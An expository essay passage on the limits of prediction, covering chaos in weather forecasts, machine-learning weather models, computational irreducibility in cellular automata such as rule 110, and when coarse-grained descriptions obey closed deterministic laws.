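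Today's forecasts fail before small-scale errors become the main problem. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensembles in which the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that these errors, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest scales, may often limit forecasts of mesoscale weather, which covers tens to hundreds of kilometres. This fits the ICON results, in which forecasts improved steadily until initial errors were a tenth of their current size. Better measurements of the large scales can therefore still improve forecasts.

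Seasonal forecasts reach months ahead because they predict a season's overall conditions. Forecasters can often say that a season is likely to be warmer or wetter than usual, even though nobody can say three months ahead whether it will rain in a given city on a particular day. They rely mainly on the ocean, which changes slowly and influences the weather above it.

Averaging makes the ocean's influence on temperature easier to see. Suppose daily temperatures in a city have a standard deviation of 5 °C, and a 90-day season behaves like 18 independent five-day spells. The seasonal average then has a standard deviation of 5/√18 ≈ 1.2 °C. If an unusually warm ocean raises the expected temperature by 2 °C, that increase is much smaller than the standard deviation of daily temperatures but larger than that of the seasonal average. An agent who knows the state of the ocean can therefore make a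 useful forecast of the seasonal average, but the same knowledge barely helps to forecast any particular day. The seasonal forecast also fails if the ocean changes unexpectedly.

### Weather models that learn from past weather

Since 2022, researchers have built weather models from neural networks. The networks usually learn from a reanalysis, which reconstructs decades of past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. A network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, typically 6 or 24, and makes longer forecasts by taking its own output as the next input. It does not simulate the small-scale motions that the data leave out. These networks rival or outperform the best physics-based models on common measures of accuracy for forecasts of up to about ten days, so they are a good test of how much small-scale detail a forecaster can ignore.

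In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran one such network, Pangu-Weather, from very slightly different starting conditions. The differences grew slowly, without the rapid early growth seen in physics-based models.

In their 2026 study, Selz and Craig extended the test to six models, including NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with a conventional solver. The initial differences were a thousandth of present uncertainty. Pangu-Weather and a larger network, Aurora, again showed no rapid error growth, and their forecast horizons kept lengthening as the initial error shrank. If these two models were right, there would be no finite limit to how far ahead the atmosphere could be predicted. GraphCast showed rapid growth and a limit of about 15 days, but the growth came from numerical noise. Two other models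 lost their rapid growth when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. Early errors had concentrated where rain was falling in ICON, but they did not do so in any of the six models.

All these forecasts started from 26 June 2021, and Selz and Craig judged the networks against a physics-based model rather than against the atmosphere. They conclude that the physics-based models are more reliable on this question, which is reasonable because the physics-based results agreed across several resolutions and the networks disagreed with one another.

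Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models that generate whole ensembles, with 50 forecasts from each, all from the same starting date. In all four, the spread between forecasts moved from smaller to larger scales over five days, as Lorenz's argument requires. They report that the models still reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. At 400 kilometres, only the ensemble version of NeuralGCM gave a meaningful test of this growth, because the other three models started with about as much spread as that scale allows.

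Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion from GraphCast's success. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used an algorithm to adjust the initial state so that GraphCast's forecast matched the following 14 days of reanalysis as closely as possible. This reduced the mean squared error at ten days by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they repeated the adjustment over 32 days with more precise arithmetic. These forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days and were still statistically better than the unadjusted ones at 33 days. They argue that the most natural explanation is that the large-scale atmosphere is at least this predictable and small-scale errors affect it only weakly.

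However, the algorithm used the same weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict. GraphCast is itself chaotic, so tiny changes to its starting state can greatly alter its forecast some weeks later. An algorithm given the outcome can choose changes that bring the forecast close to it, whether or not they make the starting state more accurate. The forecasts that Vonich and Hakim adjusted over 14 days did keep an advantage until about day 30. But a forecast that has been brought close to the true weather on day 14 is much like a new forecast started that day, so it should stay skilful for a while.

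Vonich and Hakim offer some evidence that the adjustments were partly real corrections. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which independent observations suggest the reanalysis makes too weak. Giving Pangu-Weather the adjusted states also reduced its error at four days, but by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that the adjustments partly compensate for faults in GraphCast and that nobody yet has a way to find such states in advance.

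In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the initial state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast's internal parameters for each forecast. This gave a similar improvement, as did adjusting both together, however they divided the correction between the two. The original 86 per cent improvement therefore doesn't show how much of the error came from the initial state.

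To separate the two sources, Vonich and Hakim next accepted a change to the initial state only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64 per cent to 10 per cent, and GraphCast's forecasts improved about as much as before. Changes that help both models are more likely to be real corrections to the estimated state of the atmosphere, but choosing them still required knowledge of later weather. The GraphCast experiments show that a coarse model can follow the real atmosphere for a month from a suitable starting state, but not that a forecaster could have known that state at the time.

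### When coarse variables have longer horizons

Coarse variables often stay predictable for longer than fine detail, because errors in fine detail grow quickly but soon reach a maximum. Suppose that errors in a system's small eddies start at a thousandth of their maximum and double every hour. After ten hours they stop growing, because the forecast of the small eddies is no better than a guess. Suppose also that they have by then caused an error in a coarse variable of 1 per cent of its range, and that this error then doubles every three days. A user who can tolerate an error of 32 per cent can use the coarse forecast for another five doublings, or 15 days.

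An agent that applied the exponential formula with the one-hour doubling time throughout would expect the coarse forecast to fail after about 15 hours. As *Predictability* notes, a system can have both a large Lyapunov exponent and a long predictability time. Measuring the small eddies a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten hours, so the agent loses little by ignoring them.

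The horizon depends on how strongly the small scales affect the large ones. If the small eddies disturb the coarse variable by 16 per cent of its range instead of 1 per cent, only one doubling remains, and the horizon falls to about three and a half days. Selz and Craig suggest that the spread of errors from small scales to large ones may matter much more in certain weather patterns, such as outbreaks of heavy thunderstorms over North America, which have been linked to unusually poor forecasts downstream.

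As the fish pond shows, neither coarseness nor a closed macro-law guarantees a long horizon.

A coarse model can also be misleading about how far ahead it can forecast. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, studied a simplified model of the atmosphere, also by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables that stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones that stand for small-scale processes. In the full system, tiny errors in the slow variables grew as fast as those in the fast variables, because the fast variables set the rate for both. They then trained one neural network on the slow variables alone, at widely spaced times, and another on all the variables at every time step. In the first network, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the full system. Its forecasts of those variables also had about a seventh of the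 other network's error.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that leaving out small, fast processes is a major reason why learned weather models are so accurate. A network can learn the average effect of these processes without reproducing their rapid error growth. Pangu-Weather's four versions show the same pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time stays skilful for 9.3 days, and the version that advances one hour at a time for only 2.0 days. This comparison is weaker evidence because the hourly version also feeds its own errors back in as input 24 times as often.

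The network trained on slow variables is therefore the better forecaster of the two, but it is less useful for judging how far ahead its forecasts are reliable. An agent that ran it twice from slightly different starting points and measured how fast the runs separated would underestimate how fast tiny errors grow in the real system. The agent would do better to compare the network's past forecasts with what happened, because the outcomes include the effects of everything the network leaves out.

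## Must the agent compute every step to learn the outcome?

Suppose the agent knows the laws and, from perfect measurements, the exact starting state. It still has to calculate the outcome before the event happens. How long this takes depends largely on whether the system has a shortcut, meaning a way to find a later state without calculating every state in between.

The agent doesn't need to compute every step to predict the position of a puck sliding without friction. If the puck starts at position x₀ and moves at a constant velocity v, its position at time t is x₀ + vt. The agent can calculate this with one multiplication and one addition, however large t is.

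### A row of cells

Nobody knows a comparable formula for rule 110, a cellular automaton made of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together by a fixed rule about their neighbours. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives the rule in one sentence: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if the cells on both sides of it are 1. All other cells stay the same. A single 1 in a row of 0s turns into 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, and the pattern keeps growing to the left.

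An agent that wants to know the state of one cell after t steps can apply the rule t times, starting from the 2t + 1 cells that could affect it. This takes t² cell updates, or a trillion for a million steps.

A shortcut can exist even when the pattern looks complicated. In another automaton, rule 90, each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. From a random starting row, the result looks random too. But after 2ᵏ steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells 2ᵏ places to its left and right was 1 at the start. The agent can therefore jump 2ᵏ steps at once. One million is the sum of seven powers of two, so the agent can cover a million steps in seven jumps, and each final cell depends on only 2⁷ = 128 cells of the starting row.

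### Wolfram's claim

Stephen Wolfram (2002) argues in *A New Kind of Science* that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting one takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself goes through.

The word "almost" matters because an agent can always save some steps. For example, it could build a table that advances rule 110 ten steps at a time, with an entry for each of the 2²¹ (about two million) possible blocks of 21 cells. Wolfram accepts that such tables exist but argues that using them may not reduce the total effort. According to Wolfram Science's *More complicated rules [and reducibility]*, looking up large blocks saves effort only if some of them are common.

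Irreducibility concerns the number of steps, and a faster computer can perform every step sooner, as *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out. Suppose a display runs rule 110 at one step per second. A million steps take about eleven and a half days. A computer that makes a billion cell updates per second can do the trillion updates needed to find any one cell's final value in about 17 minutes. An agent that starts both at the same time will know that value more than eleven days before the display shows it, without skipping any steps.

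### What mathematicians have proved about rule 110

Wolfram's case for irreducibility starts from universality. A system is universal if, given the right starting state, it can imitate any Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Cook proved that rule 110 is universal. In his proof, the starting row encodes the machine and its tape in a central pattern, with one repeating pattern to its left and another to its right.

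Wolfram argues that nothing can systematically predict a universal system's outcome faster than the system reaches it. A universal system can imitate any machine, including one designed to predict it, so that machine would also have to predict its own outcome faster than it reaches it.

The weakness in this argument is that imitation takes extra steps. Researchers originally assumed that rule 110 needed exponentially many steps to imitate a Turing machine. If imitating 100 steps of the machine took 2¹⁰⁰ steps of rule 110, a method that predicted the result of those 2¹⁰⁰ steps in 100 would match the Turing machine's own speed. Rule 110 could then be universal and still have an enormous shortcut.

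Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that the imitation takes only polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps imitated. It follows that predicting t steps of rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the P-complete problems are among the hardest of these to speed up by dividing the work among many processors. If a reasonable number of processors could solve one P-complete problem in a time that grew only as a power of the logarithm of its size, they could do the same for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

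This result applies directly to forecasts over a finite time, which universality alone does not. It is good evidence that no shortcut as powerful as rule 90's works for rule 110 on every starting row. Some rows are still easy to forecast, such as a row of 0s, which never changes.

The result leaves open whether the agent must compute every step. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers from universality that finding a cell's later state requires simulating each step in sequence, but no one has proved this. The running times in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that rule 110 needs at most about t² log t steps to imitate t steps of a Turing machine. Suppose someone found a way to predict T steps of rule 110 in √T steps. Using it to imitate the Turing machine would take about t√(log t) steps, still more than the t steps the machine itself takes. These results therefore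 don't rule out a method that predicts a million steps of rule 110 in a thousand, which would help an agent with a deadline.

In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) formally defined a process as irreducible if, roughly, every method of finding its nth state must compute something close to each earlier state. They proved that no method can find the nth state of such a process faster than simulation does. However, *Explaining Emergence* (2023) notes that nobody has proved that rule 110 meets the definition.

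The position is similar for rule 30, one of Wolfram's favourite examples. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), he posed as an open problem whether finding the nth cell of its centre column takes work at least proportional to n. His broader claim that irreducibility is common in nature depends on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a conjecture that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple is computationally universal.

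### Questions without a deadline

Universality proves that some questions about rule 110 are undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. The original example of an undecidable question is Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. For rule 110, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives the example of whether a particular pattern will ever appear. An agent running the automaton will eventually see the pattern if it appears, but if it never does, the agent could wait forever without finding out.

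A deadline removes this problem. To find out whether the pattern will appear within a million steps, the agent can run a million steps and check. The answer is therefore computable, but it may still come too late.

Undecidability also occurs in systems much closer to those in physics. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) showed that a single particle bouncing between mirrors can act as a Turing machine. Each time the particle crosses a certain plane, the digits of its position represent the machine's tape and internal state. Curved mirrors then stretch the distances between possible paths in one direction and shrink them in another, which shifts the digits by one place. Each round trip carries out one step of the computation. If the machine halts, the particle enters a particular region, so no algorithm can determine for every starting position whether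 the particle will ever get there.

This difficulty remains even if the agent knows the starting position exactly, unlike the difficulty in ordinary chaos. In Moore's standard example of chaos, each step moves the digits of the starting position along by one place, so an agent that knew all the digits could find a digit t steps ahead by looking t places further along.

*Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) has since shown that a particle moving in two dimensions is enough. The paper describes undecidability, alongside chaos, as a fundamental obstruction to long-term prediction. That is correct for questions about the unlimited future, but a forecast up to a fixed time is not undecidable in this sense. Limited precision would spoil the particle's computation quite soon. In Moore's scheme, a symbol 100 places along the tape affects the particle's position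 by about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the width of the apparatus. For an apparatus one metre wide, this is about 10⁻³⁰ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

In *Life Without Death is P-complete*, Griffeath and Moore studied a grid in which a cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, and then stays on forever. Predicting the grid up to a finite deadline is P-complete, but its long-term behaviour is undecidable when the starting pattern has a repeating background.

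### A computer inside the world it simulates

An embedded agent has a further handicap because its computer is part of the world and runs on the same physics. Suppose the computer tries to simulate a sealed room exactly, including itself, at twice the speed of real time. After 30 minutes, the simulation has reached the room's state at 60 minutes. That state includes the computer's own simulation, which has reached 120 minutes and contains another that has reached 240 minutes, and so on. The computer's memory at 30 minutes would therefore have to contain the room's state at 60 minutes and at every later doubling. A finite memory can't hold all this unless the room's future is simple enough to compress. Any speed faster than real time leads to the same problem, and a slower simulation never gets ahead.

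*The Slowdown Theorem* (Gorard, 2018) gives a proof by contradiction that not every physical system containing a computer has a shortcut that predicts its final state early. If every such system had one, a computer could run the shortcut on the whole system, itself included, and then steer the system into a different final state, making the prediction wrong. The physicist Seth Lloyd has used a related argument about agents who try to predict their own decisions.

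Gorard proves that at least one system has no shortcut, but not that any particular weather system or automaton lacks one. He concludes that the hypothesis of a computable universe has no predictive power, because no simulation inside the universe could reach a future state before the universe does. But astronomers can calculate an eclipse years in advance from computable laws, without simulating the universe or their own computers.

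The proof also doesn't rule out self-prediction in every case. A computer programmed to switch itself off at noon can correctly predict that it will be off at one o'clock. A simulation that includes the computer running it can't in general run ahead of that computer, but predicting the computer's future may not require running ahead if that future is simple.

Wolpert (2000), in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*, extends the limit to systems outside the computer. He proves that no computer can be sure of correctly predicting every external system, even if it is infinitely fast and receives the correct answer as part of its input. His proof assumes that the universe could also contain another computer as powerful as the first. For example, suppose one computer is asked which digit, 0 or 1, the other will print, and the other is asked which digit the first will not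 print. The first is right only if the two printed digits match, and the second only if they differ, so at least one must be wrong, however fast they are.

Like Rummens and Cuypers's argument, this rules out only a predictor that is right about everything.

### Running ahead of part of the world

The agent has a much better chance of predicting a small system that doesn't contain its computer. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) compares a pendulum with a ball in a pinball machine. The formula x(t) = A cos(ωt) gives an ideal pendulum's position at any time t, where A is the size of the swing and ω sets its rate. No such formula is known for the pinball, so the agent has to follow its bounces.

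The agent can still compute the bounces faster than the ball makes them. Suppose an adequate simulation needs 10,000 time steps for each second of play, with 1,000 operations per step. That is ten million operations, which a computer performing a billion operations a second finishes in a hundredth of a second. The agent knows where the ball will go before it gets there, even though its computer has worked through every bounce.

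The computer can keep ahead because it represents the ball by a few numbers, such as position, velocity and spin. An 80-gram steel ball contains nearly 10²⁴ atoms. If the computer had to perform even one operation per atom, a single time step would take more than 25 million years.

An embedded agent can therefore predict part of its surroundings before events happen, by coarse-graining that part and leaving out whatever doesn't affect the answer, even though it can't do this for the whole world in full detail. The part can be very large. If almost nothing were happening in an entire galaxy, a simple model could forecast its state for a very long time. A computer chip is tiny by comparison, but a slower computer may have no way to predict what the chip will do next.

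Coarse-graining is not always necessary. A fast computer can run a program written for a slow one and get exactly the same output sooner. The output depends only on the program's logical steps, so the fast computer doesn't have to simulate the slow one's electrons. For the pinball, the coarse description is only an approximation, and small errors grow with each bounce, so the forecast is still accurate for only a limited time.

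### Does irreducibility make a process unpredictable?

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility does not guarantee that a process can be predicted only by simulating it. On every interpretation of irreducibility he considers, it rules out prediction only if the predictor has to cover all cases, predict over an unlimited time or be perfectly precise, and even the best scientific forecasts do none of these things. Some philosophers have treated irreducibility as such a guarantee. Mark Bedau, for example, used it to define emergent phenomena, the large-scale features of a system that seem surprising given what is known about its parts.

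He begins with the halting problem. No single algorithm can tell for every program whether it will halt, but different algorithms could still give correct answers for broad groups of programs.

He next criticizes the idea that a process is irreducible if no other method has a better growth rate, the rate at which the work increases with the length of the forecast. If a colony starts with one bacterium and doubles every generation, counting each new bacterium separately takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations, or more than a billion for 30. Doubling the total each time takes only 30 operations, although this method also goes through every generation. Using a formula for 2ⁿ is even faster.

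But a better growth rate guarantees less work only when n is large enough. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes a version of the doubling method that does extra work in each generation. It is slower than counting every bacterium until about the tenth generation, even though its growth rate is much better. Definitions based on growth rates, including Zwirn and Delahaye's, therefore don't guarantee that a process is unpredictable over short times.

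He also points out that people often find good approximate answers to problems that are very hard to solve exactly, such as seating wedding guests with their friends and away from their enemies. He cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld's finding that coarse-graining can turn an apparently irreducible cellular automaton into a predictable one.

An approximate prediction counts as a success because predictions can be more or less accurate. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with the Brier score. Each forecast gives one probability to "rain" and another to "no rain". The probability of what happened is compared with 1 and the other with 0, and the squares of the two differences are added. The score is the average of these sums over all the forecasts, and it ranges from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. A forecaster who is 60 per cent confident every day and right on six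 days out of ten scores 0.48.

The best reply is that some coarse outcomes depend on the exact result of a computation. Suppose a computer controls a sluice gate above a valley. It will run a long program and open the gate at noon if the final output is 1. Whether the valley floods is a coarse question with a deadline, but approximating the computation may be useless, because an output cannot be nearly 1. If the agent has no shortcut, no faster computer and no other evidence, it can do no better than give each outcome a probability of 50 per cent. Its Brier score will then be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, whether or not the valley floods.

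Coarse-graining also has limits for the systems that Tabatabaei Ghomi discusses. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports that some automata, including rule 30, seem impossible to coarse-grain. Moore found that even long-term averages, such as the rate at which particles escape from a region, can be uncomputable in his particle system, so averaging away the detail doesn't always make them predictable. Tabatabaei Ghomi could answer that these averages involve infinite time, and Moore agrees that an agent can calculate an average over any finite number of steps.

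The sluice gate is a harder case because its deadline is finite. It doesn't refute Tabatabaei Ghomi, who denies only that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability, but it shows that a coarser question isn't always easier to compute. The agent has to find out whether the quantity it cares about depends on the details it wants to skip. The opening of the gate could depend on every step of the program, even if the height of the flood afterwards depends on very few details.

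## When does a coarse description have deterministic laws of its own?

An agent can safely skip a system's details if the quantity it cares about never depends on them. A closed macro-law guarantees this for every later step. To state the condition exactly, let x be a microstate, f the rule that gives the next microstate, and π the coarse-graining, so that π(x) is the macrostate containing x. A closed macro-law is a rule F such that

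π(f(x)) = F(π(x)) for every microstate x.

The agent finds the left-hand side by advancing the microstate one step and then coarsening the result, and the right-hand side by coarsening first and then applying F. The two must agree for every microstate, so all the microstates in one macrostate must go to the same next macrostate, though not necessarily to the same microstate. If the two sides agree for one step, they agree for any number of steps, so the agent can discard the detail at the start.

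Every system has two coarse-grainings that meet this condition but don't help the agent. One gives each microstate its own macrostate, so it discards no information. The other puts all the microstates into a single macrostate, so the prediction that the system will stay in that macrostate is always correct but gives the agent no information.

### A cycle of four states

Suppose a system has four microstates and steps through them in order, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1. An agent could group them into odd states, {1, 3}, and even states, {2, 4}. Odd states always lead to even ones and vice versa, so the macro-law is that odd and even alternate. An agent that knows only that the current state is odd can predict whether the state will be odd or even a million steps later, but it will never find out whether an odd state is 1 or 3.

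The agent could instead group the low states, {1, 2}, and the high states, {3, 4}. State 1 leads to a low state and state 2 to a high one, so "low" has no single successor. Neither does "high". An agent that observes "low" and has no reason to favour 1 over 2 must give each outcome a probability of 50 per cent. The system seems to move by chance, although its microstates still follow the same deterministic rule.

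The coarse description becomes deterministic again if it includes the previous macrostate as well as the present one. The macrostates run low, low, high, high, and then repeat. If the last two were low and low, the system is in state 2 and the next macrostate is high. If they were high and then low, the system is in state 1 and the next is low. Each macrostate is the opposite of the one two steps earlier.

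The present and previous macrostates together identify the microstate exactly, so the agent is no longer ignoring anything. It still benefits, because it got the missing detail by waiting one step and did not need a finer instrument.

A deterministic system need not have any useful closed macro-law. A cycle of four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and only the odd–even grouping is both closed and useful. A cycle of five states can be grouped in 52 ways, but none is both closed and useful, because if any two states share a macrostate, applying the rule repeatedly forces all five into it.

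### Searching for closed laws in cellular automata

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched systematically for closed macro-laws in the 256 elementary cellular automata, where a cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. This family includes rules 30, 90 and 110. They reported the search in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2005).

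The method divides the row into blocks of N cells and chooses a projection that assigns a coarse value to each of the 2ᴺ possible blocks. It then runs the original automaton for N steps on every possible arrangement of three adjacent blocks and records what the middle block becomes. Three blocks are enough because influence travels only one cell per step. If the coarse values of the three blocks always determine the coarse value of the middle block N steps later, the coarse row is itself a cellular automaton with its own rule. If two arrangements with the same coarse values lead to different coarse values for the middle block, the projection fails and the search tries another.

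Rule 128 is a simple example. A cell is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. We can group the cells into blocks of two and give a block the coarse value 1 only if both its cells are 1. After two steps, both cells of a block are 1 only if all six cells in that block and its two neighbours were 1 at the start. A coarse cell is therefore 1 after two steps only if it and both its coarse neighbours were 1, so the coarse cells also follow rule 128.

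Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for valid projections in two ways. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every projection onto the values 0 and 1 except the two that give all blocks the same value. They also tried merging just two block values, then merging more wherever the condition failed. This second search finds a valid projection for a given block size if one exists, but the coarse automaton often has many more than two values.

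Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with the versions of each that are mirrored, swap 0 and 1, or do both. They suspect that with more computing power they could have coarse-grained these too.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's most useful example is rule 184, a simple model of traffic on a single-lane road. Each cell contains a car (1) or is empty (0), and at each step every car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. They grouped the cells into blocks of two and recorded only the number of cars in each block (0, 1 or 2). These counts follow a simple macro-law: every two steps, one car passes from each block to the next if the first block has a car and the next is not full. The agent can forecast where the jams will be without knowing which of the two cells in a block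 a car occupies.

Counting cars is not enough for longer blocks. A block of eight cells has nine possible counts, from 0 to 8. The coarse automaton that Israeli and Goldenfeld found has 15 states, so some arrangements with the same number of cars must map to different states. Fifteen states is still far fewer than the 256 of the full block.

### The universal automata

Rule 110 matters most for the argument about irreducibility, because it can simulate any computer. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it with blocks of five cells, giving the block 01010 the coarse value 1 and every other block the value 0. The pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row, because rule 110 never produces it. Every coarse cell is therefore 0 after the first coarse step, and the coarse automaton is rule 0, which sets every cell to 0.

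This is correct for a universal automaton, but the forecast is only that a certain pattern will be absent. Israeli and Goldenfeld add "however trivial" when they call rule 110 predictable at the coarse level.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also found coarse-grainings of rule 110 that keep much more. With blocks of 12 cells, the agent can do without 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block values, because the distinctions it drops make no difference later on. But the coarse-grained automaton still reproduces all of rule 110's long-term behaviour, so it is just as hard to predict over the long run. They describe the gain as a constant saving at each block size.

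A universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik gave a somewhat better result. Each cell has 14 possible states, and the designers left part of the rule table undefined. When Israeli and Goldenfeld completed the table by having cells stay unchanged in the undefined cases, they could coarse-grain the automaton to one with four states in which nothing ever changes. The three non-blank states of the coarse automaton mark kinds of structure that persist in the original. An agent could use the coarse automaton to forecast that those structures will stay where they are, but not to forecast anything the original computes.

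Israeli and Goldenfeld show that a more interesting reduction is possible in principle by imagining an automaton in which each cell holds two symbols, one following rule 110 and the other following rule 128. The combined automaton is universal, but ignoring the first symbol leaves rule 128, which is easy to predict. The example is valid, but the two symbols never interact, so the forecast covers only the part that was already easy to predict.

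These cases show that a universal system can have a predictable coarse description. They give much less reason to think that an agent can predict what it wants to know about such a system. For example, the sluice gate opens if a program's final output is 1, and none of these coarse-grainings would reveal that output.

### Would an agent want the surviving variable?

Rule 146 is not known to be universal, but its behavior looks random from most starting rows. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it to rule 128 by grouping cells into blocks of three and giving a block the value 1 only if all its cells are 1. Rule 128 then predicts exactly which blocks will be all 1s.

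If the starting row is random, however, there are soon almost no solid blocks left. A block starts solid with probability 1/8. It is solid after one coarse step only if it and both its neighbours started solid, which has probability 1/512. After two coarse steps the probability is 1/32,768. The forecast is therefore nearly always that a block will not be solid, while the cells keep changing in a complicated way.

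The example also shows what the agent loses. The effects of some discarded details die out, so losing them makes no difference in the long run. Other details have effects that spread along the row without limit but never alter the coarse values. Israeli and Goldenfeld call these details relevant, and reducing a complicated rule such as 146 to a simple one such as 128 always means discarding some of them. An agent that later becomes interested in a particular cell will have discarded information that mattered.

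In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used blocks of up to seven cells to extend the search for coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another. They found 56 that searches with smaller blocks had not found. The following counts group their list by coarse rule.

| Coarse rule | New coarse-grainings | What happens to the coarse cells |
|---|---|---|
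| 0 and 255 | 32 | All take the same value and keep it |
| 204 | 12 | Each keeps its starting value |
| 51 | 4 | Each switches value at every step |
| 170 and 240 | 4 | Each copies its neighbour on one side |
| 128 and 254 | 4 | Solid regions of one value shrink |

Over half of the new coarse-grainings work the same way as the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0. Song and Grochow exclude a projection as trivial only if it gives every block the same value, so these cases count as successes. In most of the others, the coarse cells stay put, alternate or move sideways. Such laws could be useful if the agent cared about the pattern that persists or moves, but the search doesn't select for patterns the agent cares about.

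Smaller blocks gave some more active coarse rules, including several based on parity (whether a group of cells contains an odd or even number of 1s), such as rule 90. If the agent replaces each pair of cells with its parity, the coarse row also follows rule 90, and the agent can repeat the process with blocks of 4, 8, 16 and so on.

A macro-variable that follows a closed law can still be hard to measure. The law for parity is exact, but an agent that misreads one cell in a thousand will get the parity of a block of 1,024 cells right only about 56 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. The same errors would hardly affect its count of the 1s in the block.

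### The cost of finding a closed law

There are 2^(2ᴺ) ways to assign 0 or 1 to each possible block of N cells. That is 65,536 ways for blocks of four cells, about 4.3 billion for five and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for seven. Trying all the seven-cell assignments at a thousand a second would take about 10²⁸ years.

Song and Grochow's method builds up a projection one block value at a time and abandons it as soon as it breaks the condition. This let them search blocks of seven cells on a laptop. The work still seemed to grow about tenfold with each extra cell, so blocks of 20 cells would be far too large to search. The amount of work also depends heavily on the order in which the program considers the block values. In one case, the number of comparisons fell from 241,000 to 60 when the program happened to start from a different value.

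With blocks of up to seven cells, 20 rules still had no coarse-graining to another elementary rule. These were the 16 that Israeli and Goldenfeld had been unable to coarse-grain, plus four more. Nobody has proved that the 16 have no coarse-graining at any block size.

Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that nearly every automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. The table that describes how blocks of four cells evolve has 4,096 entries of four bits each, but it is repetitive because the eight bits of the original rule determine all of it. Larger tables are more repetitive, and Israeli and Goldenfeld expect this repetition to make coarse-grainings more common. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules had a coarse-graining, compared with about one in 16 million random tables of the same size.

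They could not test large blocks directly, so they generated random rules with repetitive tables and found that the more repetitive ones were more likely to have a valid projection. This held even when they ruled out coarse-grainings based on a single missing pattern by requiring the projection to assign 0 to exactly half of the values. The evidence supports their conjecture that closed laws are common at large scales, but it doesn't show that those laws concern anything an agent would want to forecast.

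Once an agent finds a macro-law, it can use it indefinitely, so even a search that takes a lot of computation may be worthwhile. The agent may also avoid the search by observing the coarse variables. In the seventeenth century, Robert Boyle worked out how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume without knowing any law for molecules. A law found this way has held so far but is not guaranteed to hold for every microstate.

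### When memory repairs a coarse law

Many coarse variables fail the condition because something hidden also affects what happens next. An agent that sees only the position of a pendulum can't tell which way it is moving. A second reading, taken a moment earlier, supplies the missing direction. For an ideal pendulum with small swings, the position y obeys

y(t + τ) = 2 cos(ωτ) y(t) − y(t − τ),

where τ is the time between readings and ω sets the rate of swing. If τ is a quarter of the period, the first term vanishes and the next position is the opposite of the previous one. This is the same law that the low and high states followed in the four-state cycle.

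*Predictability of Observables of Dynamical Systems* (Liu and Xiu, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for linear systems, in which the rates of change are weighted sums of the variables. If an agent observes a weighted sum of the variables, such as their average, the rate of change of that quantity at any moment is a fixed weighted sum of its present value and a finite number of its past values, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct the hidden variables. Almost any spacing of the readings works, but a few fail. For example, readings of the pendulum taken half a period apart are always equal and opposite, so the second adds no information.

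The agent may need as many readings as the full system has variables. The pendulum has two, position and velocity. For a system with as many variables as a gas has molecules, an exact law of this kind could require about as many readings, so the coarse description would not reduce how much the agent has to track. The agent would need far fewer readings if only a few of the hidden variables affected what it observes.

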